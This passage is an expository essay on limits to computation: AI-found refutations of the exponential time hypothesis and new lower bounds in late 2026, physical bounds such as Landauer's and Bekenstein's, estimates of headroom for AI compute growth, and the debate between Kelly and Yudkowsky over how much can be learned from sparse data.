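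In October 2026, AI models at two companies refuted it. OpenAI announced its proof on 26 October, and Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, published another the next day. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both refutations come with versions for the proof-checking language Lean. The new algorithms also do more than 3-SAT requires, since they count the settings that obey all the rules. Their running time is

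2^O(n log log n / √log n),

where the O stands for an unstated constant factor. The exponent is n divided by a quantity that grows without limit, roughly √log n / log log n, so it eventually falls below cn for every fixed c. That refutes the hypothesis. But the divisor grows extremely slowly. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are natural ones, the divisor is about 1.4 for a million switches and still only 2.8 for 10^100 switches.

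Dias and Lima explain one of OpenAI's methods in plain terms. If 100 switches fell into two teams of 50, and no rule mentioned switches from both teams, a computer could count the good settings of each team separately and multiply the results. It would then have to try 2 × 2^50 settings instead of 2^100. Hard puzzles don't split like this, because their rules link switches from every part of the row. The algorithm therefore adds a dial, T, that changes which switches a rule reads. The three-switch puzzle above shows how it works:

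1. The two rules share switch 2. In the second rule, replace switch 2 with a mixture of switches 2 and 3, in which switch 3 has weight T and switch 2 has the remaining weight, 1 − T. With the dial at 0, the puzzle is the same as before.
2. At T = 1, the second rule reads only switch 3, so the puzzle splits. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, which gives a count of 3 × 1 = 3.
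3. As the dial turns, the count follows a straight line. A separate calculation at T = 1 gives its slope, −2.
4. Following the line back from T = 1 to T = 0 gives 3 + 2 = 5, the correct count for the original puzzle.

In larger puzzles the line becomes a curve, and determining it requires readings at several dial positions. Even at those positions the puzzle splits only approximately, so the algorithm must also try every combination of some summary facts about each team, such as how many of its switches are on. OpenAI's construction balances these two kinds of work so that the total falls below 2^n for large enough n.

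The running time of OpenAI's algorithms drops below 2^n only on impossibly large inputs. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Stefan Szeider of TU Wien used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate where the algorithms stop being a plain exhaustive search. The one with the best running time tries every setting of the variables on all inputs with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The one with an adjustable parameter does the same on all inputs with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. No computer could store a puzzle that large, so on any puzzle anyone will ever pose, OpenAI's algorithms do what people could already do in 1999.

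Dias and Lima asked how large a puzzle must be before OpenAI's proof guarantees that the faster of these two algorithms beats exhaustive search. For puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch, the total number of switches and rules, written in binary, must have more than a billion digits. Szeider's threshold for the same algorithm has about 131,000 binary digits.

Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm beats the best existing methods only on problems far too large to arise in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) improves the construction and examines problems with as many clauses as variables. The improvements lower the size at which the algorithm wins from about 2^33,858 clauses to about 2^420, which is still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Majdoddin, working with Claude models, also proved that a broad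 family of similar algorithms cannot gain any advantage on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, under a simplified count of the computation they need. Better constants would not make this type of algorithm usable, because it would need a kind of step that no known construction provides.

### What the refutation left standing

The new algorithms don't help with many other NP problems. As Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the best methods still take roughly 2^n steps for the travelling salesman problem and 2^(n/2) for Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. Both problems can be translated into 3-SAT, but the translations add too many variables. If a translation turned 50 cities into 2,500 variables, even a method that needed only 2^(n/10) steps for n variables would take 2^250 steps, compared with about 2^50 for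 existing methods.

Much milder growth in the number of variables is enough to cancel the gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists some problems that benefit in theory, such as finding a large set of points in a network with no links between them. But for problems whose solution must form a connected piece of the network, a natural translation needs about n log n variables. The new algorithms divide the exponent by less than √log n, so multiplying the number of variables by log n more than cancels the saving.

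The many limits that rested on ETH have lost their support, but this does not make them false, and most survive in a slightly weaker form. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1990. One equivalent version of it excludes any 3-SAT algorithm with a running time like 2^(n^0.99). The new algorithms don't violate it, because their exponent, n divided by a very slow-growing function, eventually exceeds n^0.99. ETH implied that finding a round trip through every point of a flat network without crossings could not take substantially less than 2^(n^0.5) steps, and the older hypothesis still implies that it cannot take as few as 2^(n^0.49). Rough estimates of how hard these problems are have therefore barely changed, despite a headline in *Wired* that decades of research were irrelevant.

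### Limits that AI proved

A month later, on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-generated proofs of another limit, VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic relative of P ≠ NP had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two similar-looking quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a square table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, both are sums of products that take one number from each row and column, but half of the products in the determinant have a minus sign.

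A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products. The minus signs in the determinant let most of the work cancel, so a computer can find it in roughly n³ steps, or a few thousand here. The permanent has no such shortcut. If a 1 in the table means a particular worker can do a particular job and a 0 means they can't, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem.

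Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n-by-n matrix using only additions and multiplications takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) of them, for some constant c. This bound equals n^(c(log n)^(1/3)), and because the exponent grows with n, the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that OpenAI's version has 5/4 in place of 4/3 and that the best known method takes about 2^n steps.

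The bound is weak at practical sizes. If c is 1 and the logarithm has base 2, the bound for a table with a million rows is about n^2.7, which is less than the n³ steps the textbook method takes to compute a determinant. People can't compute large permanents because the known methods take about 2^n steps, and nobody has proved that this many are necessary.

The theorem also leaves P versus NP open. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow notes that algebraic computations might be much weaker than ordinary programs, which can also work with the individual bits of a number. He illustrates the difference between the two settings with the problem of testing whether a polynomial built from additions and multiplications is zero everywhere. A computer can do this by putting in random numbers, because a polynomial that is not zero everywhere rarely gives zero. The corresponding problem for a logical formula,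 testing whether any input makes it true, is NP-complete.

The other limit concerns the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies and is used in MRI scanners, audio software and mobile phones. The standard method since 1965, the fast Fourier transform, takes about N log N operations for N samples. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes an OpenAI proof from 24 November that determines almost exactly how many operations are needed in the linear-circuit model. In this model, each operation forms a weighted sum of two values that are already available, and only the number of operations counts. At least a constant times N√log N operations are necessary, and N(log N)^(1/2 + ε) are enough for any ε above zero.

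The same paper removed one supposed limit and proved a lower one. With a million samples, the old count is about 20N and the new one about 4.5N, so the saving is at most a factor of four or five, ignoring any hidden constants. Real programs may gain nothing, because they spend much of their time moving data, which the model doesn't count.

### Conjectures, theorems and practice

Another trusted limit fell the same autumn as ETH. Before October 2026, the best known method for multiplying two n-digit numbers took about n log n steps. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, recalls that most experts thought this was the best possible. OpenAI's model then found a method that takes slightly fewer steps. Harvey notes that most of the other results released with it, by contrast, were already believed to be true.

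Experts also erred in the opposite direction. The method taught in schools for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps, and many researchers expected better methods to eventually bring the exponent down to 2. In October, an OpenAI model found a method with exponent 9/4. In November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. That limit applies to everyone, including the company's later models, however intelligent they are.

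A theorem applies only where its assumptions hold. In 1973, Jacques Morgenstern proved that the Fourier transform needs on the order of N log N operations if no constant in the calculation is larger than one. His theorem still holds, so any circuit that beats N log N for large N must use larger constants, which the new model allows. An agent that meets a proven limit can therefore look for a way to avoid the proof's assumptions, but it should not count on finding one.

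Breaking or proving a computational limit may also have little practical effect. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, writes in *What AI math is like* (2026) that most, but not all, of the new algorithms are "galactic", meaning that they outperform existing ones only on inputs too large to occur in practice. Some of the exceptions may concern cryptography, where breaking a limit could do a great deal of harm.

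### Why people solve hard problems anyway

The limits in this field mostly concern the worst case, and the puzzles people need to solve are seldom the worst ones. For example, if the rules of a 3-SAT puzzle link the switches in a simple chain, counting the solutions is trivial however long the chain is. Puzzles from engineering are less tidy, but they often have structure a program can exploit.

Most modern programs for such puzzles use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. The program sets some switches and works out what the rules then require of the others. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the combination of choices that caused it, adds a rule excluding that combination, and goes back to an earlier choice. One contradiction can thus rule out an enormous number of settings without the program having to try them. On some puzzles, CDCL still takes exponential time. Fortnow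 nevertheless predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithms that refuted ETH will ever beat CDCL in practice.

Another way round the limits is to accept a good enough solution. A delivery company doesn't need the shortest possible route if it can quickly find one that is one per cent longer. For some problems, however, even a good approximation can be hard to improve. Suppose a teacher wants to divide a class into two groups so that as many pairs of quarrelling children as possible are separated. For any class, a 1995 method by Michel Goemans and David Williamson separates, on average, at least 87.8 per cent as many of these pairs as the best division would. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, this implies that even slightly better approximations are NP-hard for a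 range of problems, including this one. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee the teacher more than about 87.8 per cent of the best possible result.

This partly supplies a theory of when good approximations are out of reach, which Genewein and colleagues found lacking. But it too concerns guarantees for the hardest inputs. A program may find the perfect division for nearly every real class, and the teacher might be satisfied with 87.8 per cent anyway.

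Fortnow makes a broader argument from such cases. In a 2022 article, he predicted that the world was heading for "Optiland", where people would enjoy most of the benefits of P = NP without its main drawback, the collapse of cryptography. Machine learning and good solvers would do the work of a fast algorithm for NP problems. Among other obstacles, he wanted an AI system that could take the informal proofs in his papers, fill in the details and verify them, but thought it was a long way off. Less than five years later, AI models were finding proofs themselves.

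If P = NP and there were a fast algorithm for NP problems, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. AI models now find many such proofs without that algorithm. Fortnow writes that the world is running out of practical problems that still require P = NP, and he asks what anyone could do with it, apart from breaking codes, that other methods cannot do.

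A heuristic, a method that often works but guarantees nothing, can fail without warning. When OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems, Fortnow pointed out in *Open No More* (2026) that the AI had solved under 10 per cent of the problems it was given. A true algorithm for P = NP would have found every proof of moderate length. The figure covers one set of problems in October and does not predict what later models can do; the lower bound for matrix multiplication came seven weeks later. The figure does show that an AI can solve some problems and still fail on most, even in a field where software can check every answer.

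Codes are the clearest exception to Optiland, because their designers choose problems without the structure that heuristics exploit. A machine that is superb at scheduling or chip design might still fail to break a well-made cipher. But such a cipher depends on a conjectured limit, which the same AI models that replace P = NP elsewhere may disprove. Buterin's list of recent discoveries includes a quantum algorithm for lattice problems, which cryptographers have used to build codes meant to withstand quantum computers. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time. If attacks of this kind become practical, people could lose cryptography even without a general method for solving NP problems.

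### Whether anyone will settle P versus NP

In his post of 3 December 2026, Fortnow says the age of AI has not changed three of his views: P ≠ NP, he will not see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", and he would be happy to be wrong about either. A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network with any possible weights, and researchers don't understand why neural networks work as well as they do. He compares putting language models on the problem to having many cavemen work together to reach the Moon.

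He also separates the mathematical question from the practical one. P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, such as one that takes n^1000 steps, which still counts as polynomial time. P ≠ NP could also be true while solvers and neural networks handle every case people care about. A proof of P ≠ NP would show that the conjectured limit is necessary, but it would not make any solver slower.

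A commenter named Patrick objected to Fortnow's confidence, arguing that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months or days, so being sure that it will fail is like being sure that people would fail for centuries. Patrick's example is the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. Someone a few hundred years ago might have called it unprovable because a proof must rule out every possible arrangement, but mathematicians eventually proved it with techniques that did not exist in Kepler's time.

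The November results favour Patrick on this point. A lower bound on matrix multiplication must also rule out every algorithm of a certain kind, including those nobody has thought of. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson writes that he had never expected a bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. He lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent when ETH fell, raised it to 96 after VP ≠ VNP, and now feels that a proof is not far away.

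Fortnow's technical objection is still a good one, because all the new lower bounds apply to restricted kinds of computation, and none provides a technique for ordinary programs. The objection explains why the problem is harder than those AI has solved, but it is a much weaker reason to expect the problem to remain unsolved in his lifetime, especially since he wrote in November that he had given up predicting what AI will prove next.

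## Physical limits on computation and resources

A proof that P ≠ NP would only show how fast the number of steps must grow with the size of the problem. The number of steps a machine can take depends on its energy, mass and size, and physics limits what it can do with each. These limits can be surprisingly close for an exhaustive search, but AI hardware and the world economy are still far from them.

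### Four bounds

| Bound | What it limits | Formula | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | Heat released per erased bit | at least kT ln 2 | 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature |
| Margolus–Levitin | Steps per second for a given energy | at most 2E/h | 3 × 10^33 per second for each joule |
| Bremermann | Bits processed per second for a given mass | at most mc²/h | 1.4 × 10^50 per second for each kilogram |
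| Bekenstein | Bits held in a region | at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) | 1.6 × 10^42 for a kilogram in a one-litre sphere |

Here T is the temperature, E is the energy, m is the mass, and R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the system. The constants are k (Boltzmann's constant), h (Planck's constant), ħ (h divided by 2π) and c (the speed of light).

Rolf Landauer of IBM proposed his bound in 1961. Erasing a bit means resetting a memory cell to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible earlier states lead to the same later one. At the level of atoms, the laws of motion never merge two states in this way. As Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), if no other part of the computer stores the lost information, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Operations that lose no information have no minimum heat output. NOT, which swaps 0 and 1, is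 an example, because its input can always be worked out from its output.

The amount of heat is tiny. The energy that a ten-watt bulb uses in a second would be enough for more than 10^21 erasures. The bound is still disputed, and *Maxwell's Demon* (2026) reports the complaint that nobody has proved it independently of the second law of thermodynamics, even though people often use the bound to defend that law. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett considers this the strongest objection and agrees that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law. If he is right, the circularity does not matter here, because a machine that beat the bound would also break the second law.

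Quantum mechanics limits how fast a system can compute. To compute, a system must pass from one state to another that is perfectly distinguishable from it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that this takes at least h/4E seconds, where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. A system that alternates between two states can reach this speed. One that passes through a long series of different states needs about twice as long per step, which gives the rate in the table. Dividing the energy among many processors leaves the total rate unchanged, because each processor runs proportionately slower.

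Hans-Joachim Bremermann had arrived at a similar figure in the 1960s by treating a computer's entire mass as energy (E = mc²). Lloyd notes that critics said the derivation misinterpreted the uncertainty principle. Even so, the result is close to Margolus and Levitin's rate, which is only twice as high for the same mass.

Jacob Bekenstein found his limit on information in 1981 by imagining an object lowered into a black hole. The object's entropy, which measures how much information it could hold, disappears from view, and the black hole's entropy rises by an amount that depends on the energy it gains. If the object held too much information for its size and energy, total entropy would fall, violating the second law of thermodynamics. In *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, Bekenstein answers several supposed counterexamples. The physicist Don Page had pictured a sphere divided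 into many thin shells, each able to trap a particle of light. Adding shells increases the number of places where the light could be, and so the information, without increasing the light's energy. Bekenstein replied that the walls between the shells have mass, and that counting their energy restores the bound.

Bekenstein limits the claim to complete, isolated objects whose own gravity is weak. *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) describes Horacio Casini's later version as proven and widely accepted, but adds that it doesn't fully capture the original idea of a limit set by size and energy.

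### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd combined these results to work out what a computer weighing one kilogram and filling one litre could do at most. His answer is about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second on about 10^31 bits. (The speed is four times Bremermann's because Lloyd uses the rate for flipping between two states. The memory is far below Bekenstein's bound, which only a black hole would reach.)

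The laptop would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would be a plasma at more than 500 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also make errors, and removing them means erasing information, which takes energy. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's power output.

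Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is a better guide to what someone might build. A kilogram contains roughly 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and changed it 10^15 times a second, the computer would perform 10^40 operations per second. Quantum computers already store bits on single atoms, so Lloyd sees no physical reason such a memory would be impossible. But reading even 10^23 bits one after another, at a trillion bits per second, would take thousands of years.

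### Trying every setting of 300 switches

A 3-SAT puzzle with 300 switches has 2^300 possible settings. Landauer's bound shows how much of an exhaustive search a given supply of energy could pay for at room temperature:

1. Sunlight reaches Earth at a rate of about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, which comes to 5.4 × 10^24 joules in a year.
2. At 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erasure, that pays for about 1.9 × 10^45 erasures, or 2^150.
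3. The Sun as a whole emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Over a lifetime of ten billion years, this pays for about 4 × 10^64 erasures, or 2^215.
4. If the search erases just one bit per setting, it needs 2^300 erasures. That is 2^85 times what the Sun could ever pay for.

The factor 2^85 is about 4 × 10^25. Even if all 200 billion stars in the galaxy were as bright as the Sun, the search would need the lifetime output of nearly 200 trillion such galaxies.

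The calculation assumes that the computer erases bits, but in principle a computer doesn't have to. Bennett showed in 1973 that any deterministic computation can be rewritten as a series of steps that lose no information, as long as the program keeps a copy of its input. A reversible search could test a setting, record the result, then run the test backwards to clear its working memory without erasing anything. On suitable hardware, the energy lost per step would approach zero as the machine ran ever more slowly.

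A reversible search would still take time. A computer with the mass of the Earth, working at Bremermann's limit, could perform 2^300 operations in about 80 million years, so the speed bound alone does not rule out the search. But that computer would be a plasma, like Lloyd's laptop, and would have the same trouble with errors. A computer of the same mass running at Lloyd's rate for ordinary matter would need about 10^18 years, tens of millions of times the age of the universe. With 400 switches, even the computer at Bremermann's limit would need about 10^38 years.

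Reversible hardware is at an early stage. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a superconducting adder from 2019 that lost 24 kT per junction, about 35 times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. That loss is impressively low, but adding two short numbers is much simpler than running a large program.

Computing at a lower temperature also reduces the energy needed for erasure, since the bound is proportional to T. On Earth this saves nothing overall, because a refrigerator has to push the heat out into warm surroundings, which takes at least as much energy as the colder computer saves. Deep space is about 3 degrees above absolute zero, so a computer there could make roughly a hundred times as many erasures with the same energy. That would add about seven switches to the search.

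The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 that a civilisation in an ever-cooling universe could think for ever on a finite store of energy. It would spend half its remaining energy in each active period, then hibernate until the temperature had halved, so that every period allowed the same number of bit erasures. Astronomers have since found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. This probably sets a minimum temperature below which nothing can cool, in which case the scheme would eventually fail.

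Quantum computers offer a larger saving. Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, can search 2^300 settings in roughly 2^150 steps. But the steps have to run one after another, which would take more than 10^22 years at 10^15 steps a second. Sharing the work among a million quantum computers would make the search only a thousand times faster.

These limits apply to searches that treat every setting alike. A conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) program, which can rule out many settings at once, solves many 300-switch puzzles in seconds on an ordinary laptop.

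### How far AI hardware and software could improve

Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues write in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) that modern computers use a billion times more energy than Landauer's minimum. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) puts the factor at 100,000 for the best logic gates. Measurements of CMOS, the technology behind nearly all of today's chips, help reconcile the two figures. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects measurements showing that switching a gate takes between about 35,000 and 35 million times the minimum for one bit, while sending a bit from one chip to another takes about a billion times the minimum.

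The energy needed to move data is also why present chip technology will probably stop well short of Landauer's bound. Sending one bit across a chip takes about four times as much energy as a 16-bit arithmetic operation. Transistors need less energy as they shrink, but the energy to charge a millimetre of wire hardly changes. Allowing for wires, transistors and leaking current, Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS chips could become about 200 times more efficient than those of 2023. They consider this estimate accurate only to within about a factor of ten, and it excludes reversible designs, which would require fundamental changes to how chips work.

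*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a research note published by Forethought, builds on that estimate. It measures AI progress in "effective compute", which treats halving the computation a program needs as equivalent to doubling the number of chips. The note excludes regulation and other human constraints.

| Source of growth | Estimated room | Basis |
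|---|---|---|
| Better software | 10^13-fold | Comparison with human learning |
| More efficient chips, present technology | about 200-fold | Ho and colleagues |
| More efficient chips, near Landauer's bound | about 10^6-fold in total | Ten erased bits per operation |
| More chips, powered from Earth | about 10^5-fold | 100 times AI's share of electricity, 3,000 times the energy supply |
| More chips, powered by the whole Sun | a further 10^9-fold | Solar collectors in space |

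Better software, chips near Landauer's bound and the energy available on Earth together allow a 10^24-fold increase in effective computation. Using all the Sun's output raises this to 10^33. Reversible computing might allow more.

The software figure matters most and has the weakest support. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. They assumed that training OpenAI's GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10^29, a gap of five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They then add 4 to 12 more, arguing that people spend little of their lives in focused study and that evolution is unlikely to have found the best way to learn. This gives a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13. They present the note as rough and say they are less confident in its conclusions than usual.

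The human brain gives some independent reason to expect that most of the room for improvement is in software. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that the brain runs on about 20 watts and calls it far more efficient than AI systems. A common but very uncertain estimate is that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, which at 20 watts is 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. That is only about five times the figure Davidson and colleagues give for good chips in early 2025. If the estimate is right, the brain's advantage comes mainly from learning more with each operation, which better algorithms could copy.

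How much more effective compute would help also depends on the problem. In an exhaustive search over the settings of on/off switches, each added switch doubles the work, so a 10^33-fold increase in computing power would be enough for only about 110 more switches. In a task where each worthwhile improvement needs a million times as much computation as the last, the same increase would allow more than five improvements in a row, which would transform the task. Nobody knows which case better describes scientific research.

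Even a limit many orders of magnitude away could start to constrain computation within the lifetime of people now alive. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, effective compute would grow by 24 orders of magnitude in 24 years, though growth may well slow down before then.

### Energy, matter and land

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu find it very unlikely that fundamental physics would prevent AI from causing explosive economic growth this century, because the economy is still so far from physical limits. They count growth as explosive if world output rises in a single year to more than 130 per cent of its previous peak.

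By one estimate, 10^40 arithmetic operations a year seem feasible on Earth. If simulating a human brain takes 10^23 operations a year, that is enough for 10^17 virtual workers, or over ten million for every living person. This would not require exotic machines, since all the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 2.5 × 10^40 operations a year at the efficiency that Ho and colleagues consider the limit for CMOS chips. However, using a large part of that sunlight for computers would leave much less for crops and forests.

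Erdil and Besiroglu also consider workers who each use as much energy as a person does today, which leaves room for three or four orders of magnitude of growth. The range arises because one part of the paper puts human energy use at 0.01 per cent of incoming sunlight, while the figures in another part imply 0.1 per cent. They find less room on land. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could grow by nearly two orders of magnitude. But people would want to keep much of the rest as farmland and forest, and may refuse to have a data centre nearby long before space runs out.

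These margins would allow explosive growth to begin but not to continue for long. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year becomes a hundred times larger in 18 years and a thousand times larger in 26. If its energy use per unit of output stayed the same, it would need all the sunlight that reaches Earth within 26 to 35 years. Capturing the rest of the Sun's light would sustain that pace for only about 80 more years. Better efficiency or a shift towards goods that need little energy would postpone these dates. Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion that physics would not block such growth early on therefore holds, but it doesn't imply that physics would be irrelevant a few decades later.

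They are less certain about ordinary resources than about fundamental physics. Economic growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and they count one new obstacle in that time, the slowing growth of population. From this record alone, a simple statistical rule gives a 40 per cent chance that another obstacle appears before growth speeds up another tenfold. After looking at energy, land and capital individually, they put the chance well below that, though how fast factories can multiply is harder to estimate than how much sunlight there is.

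Waste heat may become a problem sooner than a shortage of energy. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* argues that this heat limits AI and that better hardware cannot remove the limit. The paper is polemical, but waste heat does warm the planet. If nuclear reactors, or power beamed down from space, released a tenth as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the planet would warm by about six degrees Celsius, even without feedback from ice or clouds. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Moving computers into space would avoid the problem on Earth.

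Unlike energy, matter can be used again. A broken chip still contains its atoms, and with enough energy and skill a recycler could recover most of them. A shortage of some metal is therefore often a contingent limit, which a superintelligence might overcome by recycling, finding new deposits or designing products that don't need it. But the matter within reach is finite. Hutter distinguishes two ways for computing power to grow. Inward growth turns a fixed amount of matter into better computers, and ends when they are as good as physics allows. Outward growth turns more matter into computers, and ends when all the accessible matter is in use. An agent that reaches one of these limits can switch to the other kind of growth, but it can't continue either forever.

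### Goods that stay scarce

Some things would remain scarce even with unlimited energy and matter. The economist Fred Hirsch called them positional goods in the 1970s. If training makes every runner in a race twice as fast, there is still only one gold medal. Likewise, only one person can be the richest in town, and only one shop can have the best location on a street.

Suppose ten families want the only house on a hilltop. If automation makes all of them ten times richer, they can bid ten times as much for it, but nine will still live somewhere else. A superintelligence could design better houses, build an artificial hill or simulate the view so well that nobody could tell the difference. These workarounds would help families who want the view, but not a family that wants that particular house because its grandparents lived there or because nobody else can have it.

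Erdil and Besiroglu discuss a related scarcity, in goods that people value only when other people produce them. Computers play better chess than any human, yet the best human players still earn money from tournaments because spectators want to watch people compete. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that 5 to 10 per cent of today's economic tasks might be like this, and perhaps also some of the work of therapists and teachers. They think such preferences are very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Even if these preferences did hold back measured output, they add, energy use, chip production and military strength could still grow explosively.

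The bounds on computation depend on the laws of physics, but this kind of scarcity would hold under any laws, because by definition only one competitor can come first. How much people care about coming first can vary, however. People can create new contests, and someone who will never be the best chess player in the world may be content to be the best in the village. But new contests help only those willing to switch, and some rankings, such as which of two rival governments has the stronger army, have no good substitute.

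## What has to be observed before it can be known

Even a computer built to the limits of physics could only draw conclusions from the data it had. Kevin Kelly made this his central argument against the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog, The Technium. His main example is ageing. No intelligence, he argued, could discover how cells age by reading and thinking about every scientific paper in the world, because the papers don't contain enough of the facts. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations don't remove the problem, since someone has to check a simulated cell against real ones.

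Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science. In a later essay, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he called intelligence necessary but insufficient, and listed data, experience and perseverance among the other things that solving problems requires. (He also stressed that experiments take time, which is a separate limit.)

### How much a little data can reveal

Eliezer Yudkowsky had taken nearly the opposite view a few months earlier in his short story *That Alien Message*. In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140, and stars brighten and dim in a pattern that carries one bit of information a second. After about four million bits, the signal stops for ten years. In that time, physicists and codebreakers work out that the bits form a picture of objects in an unfamiliar kind of space, and after two more pictures they have a good theory of how the objects move. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that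 even Einstein came nowhere near using all the information in what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis, by the third frame of a falling apple.

Yudkowsky grants that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data, but the limit is high. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Suppose one of a thousand blood samples contains a virus. Testing them one at a time may take 999 tests. But if each test uses a mixture of drops from half of the remaining samples, it rules out half of them, and ten tests are enough because 2^10 is 1,024. No intelligence could guarantee success with nine, since nine yes-or-no answers distinguish only 512 cases.

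*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, concedes that science needs experiments but suggests that a superintelligence might learn from ten what a lesser mind would need a thousand to find out. It also describes inventions for which people had everything they needed except the idea. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783.

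Another of its examples is weaker. Half the people in one experiment recognised Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels, which holds about 168 bits. But they had seen his portrait before, so they only had to pick out his face from those they already knew, and 20 bits are enough to pick one face from a million. Someone who had never heard of Napoleon would have learned almost nothing about him from the picture.

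Weather forecasting provides better evidence for Yudkowsky. One way to forecast is to find a past day that closely resembles today and see what happened next. By one estimate, this would take 10^30 years of records. Today's AI weather models learned from about 40 years of records (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*), and they outperform the best physics-based models on many measures. They don't need a matching day because they learn how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and they can apply what happened in one region to another. So the estimate, though right for the older method, greatly understated how much could be learned from the data.

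### Why sparse data fit many theories

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal analysed the falling apple in detail. Titotal agrees that a few frames might be enough to work out that the world contains objects in three dimensions and that the apple falls with constant acceleration. Further frames add very little, because the twenty-first can be predicted from the first twenty.

Many theories could explain why an apple falls with constant acceleration. The Earth's mass might attract the apple, as Newton thought. The ground might exert a force on everything above it, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's theory even looks like a poor choice, because it needs an object outside the picture that is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple.

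Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by data. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes it precise. For two theories A and B and some data D,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)],

where P(A) is the probability of A before the data arrive, P(D | A) is the probability of the data if A is true, and P(A | D) is the probability of A afterwards. If the data are equally probable under both theories, the first bracket equals 1 and the odds stay where they were. More thought can improve the starting odds, for instance by favouring the simpler theory, but no analysis of these data will separate the two.

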